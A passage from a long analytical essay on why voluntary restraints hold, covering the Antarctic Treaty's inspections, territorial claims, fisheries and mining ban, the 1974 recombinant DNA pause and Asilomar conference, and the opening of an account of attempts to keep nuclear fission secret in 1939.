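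In May 1958 President Eisenhower invited the other eleven countries to negotiate. They held about sixty preparatory meetings in Washington and signed on 1 December 1959. *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* (Press and McGee, 2026) calls this a very short negotiation. The Geophysical Year probably explains the speed, because the twelve countries had just spent eighteen months doing roughly what the treaty would ask of them, and each had some evidence of how the others would behave.

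### What the parties promised

The treaty has fourteen short articles. Article I reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, maneuvers and weapons tests, though armed forces may still supply people and equipment for research. Article V bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste. In *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, published by the think tank CSIS, former State Department official William Muntean traces both bans to the seven countries with territorial claims, which did not want anyone to threaten their homelands from land they claimed but could not administer.

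Article IV leaves the territorial claims unsettled. A country that signs does not renounce its claim, weaken any basis for a future claim, or recognize anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and no activity on the continent counts for or against a claim. Before 1959, a government that built a hut or ran a post office there strengthened its legal case, which gave its rivals a reason to build too. Article IV removed this legal incentive. It also let Argentina, Britain and Chile each tell their own citizens that they had given nothing away.

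Article VII grants the right to inspect any station at any time, as well as ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading in Antarctica. It also allows inspection from the air. Every party must give the others advance notice of its expeditions, stations, and any military personnel or equipment it sends.

New rules need the approval of every member with a vote, known as a consultative party. The twelve original signatories have a permanent vote, and other members have one only while they do substantial research in Antarctica, for example by running a station. Japan's Ministry of the Environment's *Overview and key outcomes of the 48th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (2026) counts 29 consultative parties among the treaty's 58 parties. Only consultative parties may send observers. The treaty has a technical secretariat in Buenos Aires, but as NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* notes, no administrative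 body oversees its implementation, and the International Court of Justice hears disputes only by consent.

The treaty has no ordinary withdrawal clause. A party can leave only if it fails to ratify an amendment that the others have adopted, or if an amendment approved by a review conference has not taken effect after two years. Any consultative party has been able to call such a conference since 1991, and none has. Nobody could stop a state from walking out, but it would have trouble finding legal grounds for doing so.

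### What the inspectors found

Muntean, using the Secretariat's figures, counts 60 inspections between 1961 and early 2024, the last of which ended in February 2020. *The utility of inspections* (Harding, Strachan and Innes, 2016), a postgraduate certificate project at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, counts 386 since 1962. The two figures almost certainly count different things, and the 386 are probably visits to individual sites. One mission usually visits several sites, and Britain's eight missions covered 138. For the 2019–20 season, Muntean lists an American and an Australian mission, while a commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, counts 11 inspections of stations, protected areas and a runway. The 386 include inspections of ships, huts and protected areas, and many concerned the environment more than weapons.

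That works out at about seven visits a year. The Australian Antarctic Program counts 76 stations, so even if every visit had gone to one of them, each would have been inspected about once in eleven years. Some wait much longer. The Australian inspectors who reached Russia's Molodezhnaya station were the first on the ground there since 1983. Press and McGee report that some facilities have never been inspected, largely because they are difficult and expensive to reach. Only 13 of the 60 missions took place before 1985, during the rivalry that the inspections were meant for. Most stations also get a warning. In 2020 Muntean's American team gave about 36 hours' notice as a courtesy and for safety.

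Inspectors have found very little that relates to the treaty's main bans. Muntean's team visited a South Korean station, an Italian one and a Chinese one that was still under construction. The first two had military personnel, which the treaty allows, but the team found no weapons, military equipment or explosives at any of the three. The Australian Antarctic Program reported that the places its team inspected complied with the treaty's fundamental requirements.

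Most inspection recommendations are about housekeeping. *Failing to learn from inspections*, a 2015 editorial in the journal *Antarctic Science*, described the results of a decade of inspections in which observers from 15 countries visited more than 50 stations. Britain and eight other governments used the observers' reports to draw up proposals, such as installing fire alarms and managing waste better. Nearly all of the proposals failed, and some parties objected that having to report how they had responded would infringe their sovereignty.

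The parties routinely break the treaty's reporting requirements. Only 10 of the 29 consultative parties filed an annual report in each of the ten years before the 2023 meeting, and China filed nothing between 2017 and 2022. Hardly any party reports on military personnel and equipment, although the treaty requires it. Muntean calls the notification process a failure, and no party has been penalized for failing to report. The governments neglect these reports, which are tedious to prepare and which few of them miss, but they keep the bans on military bases and weapons. They must therefore have reasons to keep those bans beyond having signed the treaty.

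With so few inspections, some cheating could have gone undetected despite the clean record. A base large enough to matter in a war would be hard to hide from satellites and neighbors because it would need fuel, ships and probably a runway. Equipment with both civilian and military uses is a more serious problem, because an inspector can see an antenna without learning whom it serves. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, describes assessments that four Chinese stations can support China's satellite navigation network and that a fifth may be able to intercept signals from Australia and New Zealand.

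In January 2026 the United States inspected Antarctic stations for the first time in six years, visiting those of Australia, China, India and Russia. Alexander Gray, a former White House national security official, told the newsletter China Decoded that the administration believed China was militarizing bases and had undeclared military personnel at them, but offered no evidence. Muntean (2026), in *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica*, points out that Washington pursued its suspicions through the treaty's own inspection procedure and publicly reaffirmed its commitment to the treaty system in the same period.

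### Why the parties have kept the main bans

Antarctica never had much military value. The US Navy sent about 4,700 men there in 1946 and 1947 to train in the cold, so the treaty's ban on maneuvers did prohibit something that had already happened. But a missile in Antarctica would have been farther from Moscow or Washington than one launched from the other superpower's own territory, and submarines soon offered better hiding places. Each superpower mainly wanted to keep the other from using the continent, and the treaty did that without requiring either to give up much. The parties had so little to gain from cheating that they did not need great patience or frequent inspections to keep the agreement.

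Argentina, Britain and Chile sent warships to the Peninsula in the 1940s and early 1950s. The land's low value does not explain why they stopped, because they cared about it whatever it was worth. They probably stopped because of Article IV and because of what each claimant expected if the treaty collapsed. Its rivals would be free to press their own claims, and the United States and Russia could make new ones wherever they liked. Few claimants could expect to win that contest. In repeated prisoner's dilemma terms, Article IV lowered the temptation payoff, and the prospect of an open scramble kept the payoff from mutual defection low.

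The claimants still care about their claims. Britain made only two of its eight inspections outside the area it claims, and Argentina and Chile made all of theirs inside. The Argentine government flew an Argentine woman to its Esperanza station late in her pregnancy, and she gave birth there in January 1978. Such gestures suggest that governments think the claims might matter again one day. They can prepare for that without breaking the treaty.

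The strongest test of the arrangement between claimants came in April 1982, when Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands. Argentina and Britain, treaty parties with overlapping Antarctic claims, were at war a short voyage from the Antarctic Peninsula, but the fighting never entered the treaty area. The last action took place in June on Southern Thule, an island less than one degree of latitude north of the boundary, where British forces removed an Argentine station. That same month, both governments sent delegates to Wellington for talks on Antarctic minerals. Neither side would have gained much militarily by fighting farther south, so the war is weak evidence of how the treaty would hold if breaking it offered a large advantage. It does show that two governments at war with each other could still keep an agreement that suited them both.

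The role of scientific cooperation is harder to assess. Governments that exchange scientists, rescue one another's expeditions and meet regularly have many small reasons to stay on good terms, and the first American inspectors had instructions to preserve that friendliness. But some of this cooperation has broken down since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. According to the Lowy Institute, some delegations condemned the invasion at treaty meetings, and delegates walked out when Russia replied. Sevryuk and Petrov (2026) reported in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia* that New Zealand has stopped practical cooperation with Russia in Antarctica, though a joint declaration between the two countries remains formally in force. The bans on military bases and weapons have survived so far, so they probably do not depend on goodwill, although goodwill may have helped to establish them.

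Critics sometimes call the treaty system a closed club, as Press and McGee acknowledge. Its meetings exclude the press, and a new member has to pay for serious research before it gets a vote. This requirement may help hold the agreement together. A government that has spent decades and a great deal of money on stations has something to lose if the rules collapse, and its vote lets it veto changes it dislikes. Countries still apply. In the 1980s Malaysia led a campaign at the United Nations against rule by the few, and members responded partly by giving votes to large developing countries, including India, Brazil and China. That brought in some of the states best placed to ignore the treaty from outside, but it also added vetoes, which has made new rules harder to agree on.

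### Toothfish and krill

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources manages fishing in the Southern Ocean under a convention that the treaty parties negotiated as commercial interest grew. The convention took effect on 7 April 1982, five days after Argentina invaded the Falklands (*The governance of Antarctic krill*, 2026). The commission has 27 members, most of which can also vote under the Antarctic Treaty, and it too decides by consensus.

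The Patagonian toothfish, which American restaurants sell as Chilean sea bass, is valuable enough to repay a long and dangerous voyage. The commission estimated that in some years of the late 1990s the illegal catch exceeded the legal one. Many of the illegal ships flew the flags of countries outside the commission, which were not bound by its rules, but companies and nationals of member states owned or crewed a good number of them. Some of the poachers' main fishing grounds lay around French and Australian islands, where those countries' patrol ships could arrest them.

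The commission responded mainly by restricting the market. From 2000 it required papers for every catch of toothfish, certified by the country whose flag the ship flew, and members agreed to refuse fish without them. The big buyers, among them Japan and the United States, were members. Illegal fishing declined a great deal over the next decade, and Press and McGee credit campaign groups with a significant part in this. Barrett doubted that trade restrictions would be credible in a climate treaty. They were easier to sustain here because importing countries gave up very little by refusing one kind of fish and the licensed fleets wanted the poachers gone. But the arrests and the customs checks on importers were external enforcement. The toothfish rules recovered because governments used their power over ships and ports, so the rules are a poor example of a self-enforcing agreement.

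The present dispute is over krill, small crustaceans that whales and penguins eat and that ships catch for fish feed and food supplements. The commission stops krill fishing in the southwest Atlantic when the catch reaches 620,000 tonnes. *The krill crisis* (Walters, 2026) reports that the fleet reached this threshold on 12 August 2026 and that the fishery closed more than three months early, for the second year running. The overall limit has held, even though companies would have liked to keep fishing.

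Governments also disagree about where the fleet may fish, according to *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute* (Heilprin, 2026). An older, temporary measure spread the catch over several areas to keep ships from crowding into the waters where many penguins feed, but it lapsed when China and Russia blocked its renewal. At the 2025 treaty meeting, several parties expressed concern that the lapse had led to the region's highest krill catch in decades (Daily Maverick, 2026).

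The commission promised in 2009 to create a system of marine reserves across the Southern Ocean. Heath (2026), in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*, counts only two since then, one near the South Orkney Islands and one in the Ross Sea, which members agreed in 2016. In October 2026 members met in Hobart and failed to agree on a new reserve for the tenth year in a row. They also failed to agree on new krill rules. China and Russia have resisted most of the proposals, but members made some progress at the latest meeting. Argentina and Chile pushed hard for a reserve off the Peninsula and China proposed one of its own, according to Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026), which gives the campaigners' account. Key members also agreed to hold an extra meeting before the next annual session.

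### Deadlock on land

The treaty's own meetings have a similar problem. In May 2026 the parties met in Hiroshima and considered listing the emperor penguin as a specially protected species, because the sea ice where it breeds is shrinking. The *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that an overwhelming majority strongly supported the listing. Jiji Press's *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* (2026) names the two opponents as China and Russia. China had already blocked a similar proposal in 2022.

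The meeting also left Canada, Belarus and Turkey without a vote. Daily Maverick reported as the meeting opened that Ukraine had blocked Belarus, and that China and Russia had blocked Canada. The treaty makes research the condition for a vote, but disputes outside Antarctica now seem to affect the decision too. The parties created two protected areas and revised the plans for thirteen more. They also asked one another to file their reports and welcomed the account of the American inspection in January. Work on tourism will continue between meetings.

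China is planning a sixth station and Russia is reopening an old one, Russkaya, in Marie Byrd Land, the large sector that nobody claims. CSIS's *What Can the United States Do to Counter Growing Chinese and Russian Influence in Antarctica?* presents the two projects as a joint effort. Neither breaks the treaty, because any party may build a research station wherever it likes, and under Article IV stations cannot support a claim while the treaty lasts. Governments that worry about these stations are partly worrying about what would happen if the treaty ended.

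### What the fisheries reveal about the treaty

At first sight, the comparison between land and sea suggests that the system works until money is at stake. The two regimes share most of their members, the consensus rule and their scientific advisers. None of these was enough to prevent the rush for toothfish, so none can be the whole reason the land stayed demilitarized, although people who praise the treaty often attribute its success to them.

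The krill limit at sea held in 2025 and 2026 much as the ban on military bases has held on land, and new rules meet the same obstacle in both places. People usually miss this because they compare the bans that the parties keep on land with the new reserves that they fail to create at sea. Money cannot explain every deadlock, since the penguin proposal failed although the listing threatened no large industry.

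Much depends on which rule is already in place, because under consensus that rule stands when the parties disagree. On land, the parties agreed on broad prohibitions in 1959, and a single objection is now enough to keep them. At sea, fishing is allowed up to the limits unless all the parties agree to restrict it further, so one government can block tighter restrictions. Temporary measures are weaker still, because a government can end one by refusing to renew it. If the 1959 treaty had allowed military bases unless all the parties agreed to ban them, the same governments might well be deadlocked over bases today.

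Other differences also make the sea harder to govern. Governments run nearly all the stations on land, while private companies do the fishing and can register their ships in countries that haven't signed the relevant agreements. Ships can also leave within weeks, whereas stations stay in place for decades. Poachers profit from every extra tonne they catch, but a country would gain almost nothing by hiding one gun in Antarctica. The Antarctic Treaty also expressly leaves rights on the high seas unaffected. With so many differences between the two cases, nobody can say how much of the gap in compliance is due to money. The best evidence comes from toothfish, because poachers arrived when the fish were valuable and easy to sell, and most left when selling became harder.

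### Mining, and the year 2048

Minerals on land would be a better test of the treaty, because they would bring money into the part of the system that has worked. The treaty does not mention mining, and no treaty rule forbade it before 1977, when the parties urged their nationals to hold off while they discussed the matter. Nobody mined before then anyway, because ice, distance and cost were enough to prevent it.

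After the oil shocks of the 1970s, the parties worried that a mineral discovery would reopen the quarrel over claims. They spent six years negotiating a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions, and adopted it in Wellington in 1988. It could not take effect unless all seven claimants ratified it. In 1989, a few months after an Argentine supply ship spilled fuel off the Antarctic Peninsula and the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, Australia and France announced that they would not sign. Two years later, in Madrid, the parties signed an environmental protocol that bans all mineral activity except scientific research. It came into force in January 1998.

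The mining ban's terms are strict, but the parties have given up very little by accepting them so far. Nobody had a mine to close, and no company was waiting for permission to open one. That probably explains why the parties could replace a finished agreement with a much stricter one in about two years.

The mining ban has no expiry date, although people often say it ends in 2048. From that year, any consultative party can call a conference to review the protocol. The conference could lift the ban only with the support of three-quarters of the 26 states that had a vote in 1991, and all 26 would then have to ratify the change. Binding rules for mining would also have to be in force. The weak point is again the right to leave, because any party may give notice and withdraw from the protocol if a change adopted by the conference has not taken effect within three years.

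Some governments already suspect others of preparing to mine Antarctica. In 2024 a committee of the British Parliament heard evidence about Russian seismic surveys in the Weddell Sea, which critics took for oil prospecting. Russia had assured the other parties that the surveys were scientific, which the protocol allows. OSW's *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), from a Polish state research institute, judges that China's main economic interest for now is marine life but that it may turn to minerals after 2048. That will depend partly on metal and oil prices and on how much ice has been lost. If mining becomes profitable, the parties will for the first time be able to make a lot of money by breaking a rule that applies on land.

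## Why did scientists observe the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA?

Few governments wanted the things they promised to do without in Antarctica, but many of the biologists who paused some of their work on recombinant DNA in 1974 were eager to do the experiments they put off. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. They usually insert it into a bacterium, which copies it as it multiplies and may also produce whatever the added gene codes for.

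### From one experiment to a general pause

In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, was preparing to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumors, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might escape and spread a cancer-causing gene among people. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Mertz, who already had doubts about genetic engineering, dropped the project, and that Berg, who saw no real danger at first, suspended the work that winter after consulting colleagues.

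The technique soon became much easier. In 1972 Mertz and Ronald Davis showed that an enzyme called EcoRI leaves sticky ends on any DNA it cuts, so pieces from different sources join readily. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), used the enzyme to splice genes into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium. Boyer described the result at a conference that June, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

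Other scientists were by then asking for plasmids, and according to Time's *Doomsday*, some of them planned the same tumor-virus experiment that Berg had given up. Berg said he was "really shocked". His laboratory had lost part of its lead because of his restraint, and others could still do the experiment.

On 26 July 1974 the journal *Science* printed *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), usually known as the Berg letter. Berg signed it with ten others, including Boyer, Cohen, David Baltimore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. They asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to keep the molecules from spreading:

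- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that those strains did not already have
- joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself

The signatories asked colleagues only to weigh carefully any plan to put other animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting in early 1975. They admitted that nobody had demonstrated a risk and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

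The scientists who called for the pause chose which experiments to list partly by what others were likely to accept. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Baltimore's explanation. He thought scientists would accept the two deferrals without much thought, but that the arguments about other animal DNA were more convoluted and a strong stand on it would have made the whole statement harder to accept. Downs and colleagues' warning about treaties applies here too, because the pause held partly because it asked for something its proposers expected scientists to accept.

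### Seven months without a penalty

Nobody could punish a scientist for ignoring the letter, but Grace reports that everyone observed the pause, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account. This is not certain, because nobody inspected laboratories and Grace relies on articles by Berg and Maxine Singer, who both helped organize the 1975 meeting. However, Watson, Cohen and Boyer, who all complained bitterly about the process in later years, seem not to have named a violator.

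Academic scientists would also have had trouble benefiting from a secret breach. The reward for a discovery is mostly credit, which requires publication, and a paper published during the pause would have revealed the breach. But a scientist could have done the work secretly and published it after the pause ended, and this is much harder to rule out.

The pause changed what scientists did. Baltimore set aside polio research in which he had planned to use the new technique, according to *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a magazine history in Distillations. If the record is accurate, the scientists who had wanted plasmids for tumor-virus work also postponed that work.

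Colleagues' opinion was probably the main reason scientists observed the pause, but not the only one. Distillations reports that research around the world stopped "officially or unofficially", so some laboratories may have had instructions to stop. On 18 July 1974, when Berg announced the letter at a press conference, the NIH director promised prompt action on its recommendations. NIH paid for most of the American research in the field, so a cautious scientist might have guessed that ignoring the letter would hurt later grant applications.

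### The Asilomar conference

More than 140 scientists from 16 countries met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. About 15 journalists and a few lawyers also attended. The participants had almost no data and could not agree on how dangerous the work was. Berg noticed that scientists readily saw risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. Watson wanted to end the pause with or without guidelines. The organizers expected to lose a vote, so they planned not to hold one.

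Berg gives two reasons why the mood changed. The first was a proposal by Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, to use weakened bacteria that could not live outside a laboratory, which gave the participants an alternative to stopping the work. The second was the lawyers' talks on the last evening. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained that scientists and their institutions could be liable if the work hurt anybody, and the audience also learned that Department of Labor inspectors might have authority over their laboratories. The organizers wrote their recommendations overnight. The participants insisted on voting on them the next morning, and one observer never counted more than five or six hands against any part of the document. Cohen, who voted against it, later said that people who disagreed had been afraid to say so. If he was right, the social pressure that had sustained the pause also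 made support for the new rules look broader than it was.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the scheme. Its main principle was that the barriers used to keep organisms from escaping should match the estimated risk of each experiment. These barriers could be physical, such as a sealed room, or biological, such as Brenner's weakened bacteria. The standards would start high and change as scientists learned more.

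| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| **Minimal** | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking |
| **Low** | Putting frog DNA into bacteria | Also no pipetting by mouth, and safety cabinets for work that makes a spray |
| **Moderate** | Putting mammal DNA into bacteria | Also gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, and weakened bacteria |
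| **High** | Making a very virulent human pathogen resist more antibiotics | Also airlocks, showers, filtered exhaust air, and rigorously tested bacteria |

Some experiments stayed off limits, including work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or with toxin genes, and cultures of more than ten liters that could make harmful products. But most scientists could now resume their research if they took the right precautions, so they had less to gain by breaking the rules than during the pause.

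### Rules with money behind them

NIH's advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted interim rules based on the Asilomar statement. Universities had an external enforcer from 23 June 1976, when NIH issued formal guidelines that scientists had to follow as a condition of their grants. NIH could suspend a grant, end it or attach conditions. Baltimore told Grace that NIH supplied more than 90 percent of research money at the time. Two private funders, the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, also required compliance.

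Private companies that took no NIH money could legally ignore the guidelines. Baltimore and Berg both told Grace that companies followed them anyway, and Berg thought they did so more faithfully than almost any university. He said their plants stood in the middle of communities that would have picketed and closed them on learning that they were taking risks with recombinant DNA. Secure buildings were cheap by comparison. This is a plausible case of punishment by bystanders, but the evidence is the recollections, forty years later, of two men who had helped create the system.

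Yi tells a more complicated story about Genentech, which Boyer founded with the investor Robert Swanson in April 1976. Genentech wanted bacteria that could make human insulin, but cloning the natural human gene required a laboratory with the highest level of containment. The company hired chemists to build an artificial gene instead. This was a legal way around the guidelines, which were mainly concerned with unknown fragments of animal and virus DNA. Arthur Riggs, one of the chemists, recalled that the controversy had changed the company's plan. The rules thus affected even a private firm, although Genentech was not really outside them, since much of its early work took place in Boyer's university laboratory.

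Stanford, which held the patent rights to Cohen and Boyer's method, said it would require licensees to follow the guidelines. Yi finds little evidence that the patent controlled anyone's conduct. NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and again in January 1980, when it put nearly all experiments at the lowest level of concern.

### The breaches of 1977 and 1980

In early 1977 three groups were racing to clone the insulin gene. Axel Ullrich, a young researcher in Howard Goodman's laboratory at UCSF, cloned the rat version using a plasmid called pBR322. NIH's advisory committee had approved pBR322, but the NIH director had not yet certified it, and the guidelines required both. Ullrich apparently thought the committee's approval was enough.

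The sources disagree about when Ullrich and his colleagues learned of the mistake. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, gives the date as 1 March. Yi, citing the university's own report to NIH, says that they learned of it on 4 February and continued to work with the clones. An honest mistake would explain the original breach under either account, but if Yi is right, it would not explain the work they did after 4 February.

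Ullrich destroyed the clones on 19 March, after the head of his department had talked to NIH's deputy director. He repeated the work with another plasmid, which NIH certified on 18 April and which Cook-Deegan describes as technically inferior and less safe. The laboratory directors announced their success at a press conference on 23 May without mentioning the breach. *Science* made it public that autumn. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were asking how the group had repeated the work so fast, because a Harvard team was taking much longer over similar experiments. Yi also records a suspicion that the published experiment had not taken place as described. A writer who observed Boyer's laboratory in this period thought it "seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

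Martin Cline's breach was deliberate. Cline, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wanted to treat inherited blood diseases by putting working genes into patients' cells. In May 1979 he asked a university committee to approve an experiment on people with sickle cell disease. The committee had not yet decided when he treated two women in Italy and Israel in July 1980, as The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980) reported. Both women had beta-thalassemia, another inherited blood disease.

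In *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982), the US government's Departmental Appeals Board lists what Cline did wrong, though it does not name him. He had no approval from UCLA or NIH. An Israeli committee had approved a plan without recombinant DNA, and he used recombinant DNA without telling the committee beforehand. In Italy he had only the spoken consent of a division head. On his return he learned that the UCLA committee had rejected his proposal because it wanted more mouse experiments first.

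UCLA asked Cline to step down temporarily as a division chief. NIH withheld $162,283 for the later years of one grant, put conditions on his others, and required advance approval for his future work with human subjects or recombinant DNA. Cline argued that the review process was slow and that the patients had faced no extra risk. The board upheld the penalty in August 1982, two years after the experiments. It ruled that his later claim that the experiments were harmless did not excuse him.

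NIH penalized Cline even though he had done the work abroad and paid for it partly with non-federal money. But it could not stop him in advance. It could only give other scientists a reason to avoid a similar breach.

### Which explanations fit the dates?

Grace lists eleven factors that participants and observers thought important. Some of them came too late to explain the first seven months, though they may have mattered later.

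Dworkin's talk about legal liability frightened the scientists at Asilomar because most of them had apparently never thought about being sued. His warning probably helped the organizers win the vote, but it cannot explain why people complied in 1974, because they had already observed the pause for seven months when he gave it.

Fear of legislation probably mattered before the conference, though most of the evidence dates from the conference or later. Brenner repeatedly warned participants that the government would step in if they did nothing, and Singer wrote in 1976 that scientists were trying to stop any interest in legislation. Their fears were reasonable. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium in 1976, and members of Congress had introduced 16 bills by 1978, one of which proposed fines of up to $50,000 and prison for violations. None of the bills passed. The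 threat gave scientists a common interest in looking responsible, but each would still have been tempted to continue the experiments while others held back.

NIH funding explains much of the compliance after 1976 but less of the earlier pause, which, Grace notes, nobody enforced. The funding also could not have had much direct influence on laboratories in other countries. National funders in some of those countries were drawing up their own codes.

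The small size of the field is an explanation that fits the dates better. People who wanted to do the experiments asked the inventors for materials, so the inventors heard about their plans. Cohen and Boyer, who knew the technique best, had signed the letter. Pollack's telephone call in 1971 shows how much one colleague's objection could achieve. Martin Rees, a British astronomer who has written about scientific risks, suspects that such a consensus would be harder to reach now because there are more scientists and they compete harder.

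But even in a small field people could keep secrets. In 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with Boyer and Cohen to put frog DNA into bacteria, and Berg did not know about it until they had finished. He was upset because his group lost the credit for being first. So the biologists knew less about one another than Ellickson's ranchers did.

The pause was also short, and it had a planned end. It ended with a meeting at which the same people would write the next set of rules, and most of them expected to work in the same field for decades, so it was not the kind of known last round that should make cooperation unravel according to the theory of repeated games. Seven months was a tolerable delay if everybody else was waiting too, but nobody knows whether the pause would have survived a second year. Watson had suggested the meeting partly to limit the delay, and by the time it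 took place he regretted signing the letter and was calling himself a "jackass".

Commercial pressure was weak but already present in 1974. Stanford filed its patent application on Cohen and Boyer's technique that November, during the pause, which both men had endorsed. The filing broke no promise, because the letter calling for the pause covered experiments, not patents. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Companies could not easily have broken the pause, because hardly any of them employed people who could use the technique.

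By 1977 there was a race for a valuable drug, and the known breach at UCSF happened during that race. Profit may have led to a breach when the absence of a penalty alone had not, but it is hard to be sure because the later period was also much longer, with many more laboratories, more complicated rules and more people looking for violations. Cline's motive seems to have been different, since he told NIH that he used recombinant genes because they made the treatment more likely to work.

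Conscience also had some effect. Mertz said she did not want to be the person who "created a monster that killed a million people", and she gave up a promising project because of a very small risk. She belonged to a generation of students who had protested against the Vietnam War, and older scientists remembered the atomic bomb. Some scientists were also concerned for their own safety, because laboratory workers would have been the first to catch anything dangerous. After a meeting on tumor viruses in January 1973, Berg had his staff tested for antibodies to SV40, and all of them had been exposed.

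The dates suggest that scientists observed the pause because they were a small group whose careers depended on one another's good opinion, and because the delay was brief and applied to everyone, so none of them lost ground to a rival. Few companies had yet entered the field. Later research pauses have had only some of these advantages.

### Criticisms of the pause

Critics have long complained that the scientists set too narrow an agenda. Baltimore opened the 1975 conference by excluding the genetic engineering of human beings and biological weapons from discussion. The organizers considered but did not invite Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss who would benefit from the technology and who would bear its risks. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who attended, told the scientists that society should decide how to weigh risks against benefits.

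Berg replied that the excluded subjects were not yet urgent and that there was no time for them. He and Baltimore thought the conference succeeded because it kept to technical questions. They pointed to later meetings on embryonic stem cells, where religious and moral disagreements made consensus impossible. They are probably right about what made agreement possible, but keeping to technical questions meant that the agreement did nothing about the uses that worried the critics most. Grace cites evidence, which came out after the fall of the Soviet Union, that Soviet scientists had used recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons.

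Another objection is that the danger turned out to be tiny. Watson called the pause "a silly emotional response", and Berg wrote in 1978 that more than 250 studies had found no sign of harm. Berg later conceded that the scientists had overestimated the risks, but said that caution was sensible when they had no data. Grace finds that experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known better. Baltimore said in 2025 that things "would have been a lot worse" without the conference.

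The hindsight argument does not affect the question of compliance, because scientists had to decide without hindsight. It does limit what the case can show about safety. If an organism had been truly dangerous, a single escape would have been enough to release it, and Grace doubts whether the Asilomar precautions would have prevented one for long. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, later found that the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed, because they could survive on nutrients from broken wild bacteria.

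The pause lasted seven months, but the burden on scientists continued after the conference ended. Watson recalled waiting a couple of years before he could do the work he wanted, and answering politicians and journalists became almost a second career for Berg. Some people discount the pause because it was short and most experiments outside the two listed types could go ahead, but this leaves out the later burden.

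Holding back also hurt some scientists more than others, which is Yi's main contribution to the anniversary debate. Berg's group stopped first, in 1971, and Cohen and Boyer then used the opening to develop gene cloning with material that seemed less dangerous. In 1972 Mertz built the molecule she had planned to clone and told a scientific meeting that she had sterilized it instead of putting it into bacteria. Berg shared a Nobel Prize in 1980 for his earlier work on recombinant DNA, but Mertz and Morrow received no share of the patent. Mertz came close to getting the sucker's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, because she held back three years before anyone asked the rest of the field to do the same.

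## Which other research pauses held, and which broke?

A biologist who secretly broke the 1974 pause would have gained a head start, but the other laboratories could have kept waiting. When physicists tried to keep nuclear fission secret in 1939, a single paper from one team would have revealed what the others were withholding. Pauses also differ in how many people it takes to break them. Making a dangerous flu virus requires a high-security laboratory and a funder, and the work earns little credit until a journal publishes it, whereas one determined scientist with a few helpers can edit the genes of a human embryo.

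### The attempt to keep fission secret

At the end of 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin discovered that neutrons can split uranium atoms. If each split released enough neutrons to cause at least one more, the result would be a chain reaction, and possibly a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, had worried about such a reaction since 1933. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and one or two other countries. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* uses letters and interviews to reconstruct how Szilard tried to put the idea into practice.

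On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was working on the same problem, and said he might later send a cable about secrecy. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had answered Szilard's idea with "Nuts!" Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy. No cable had come by March, when the French published their finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

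Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait. When he learned of the French paper, he thought there was nothing left to protect. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per split, which determines whether a chain reaction can keep going. He also thought the French would eventually have to join, because the Americans could read French results without sharing their own.

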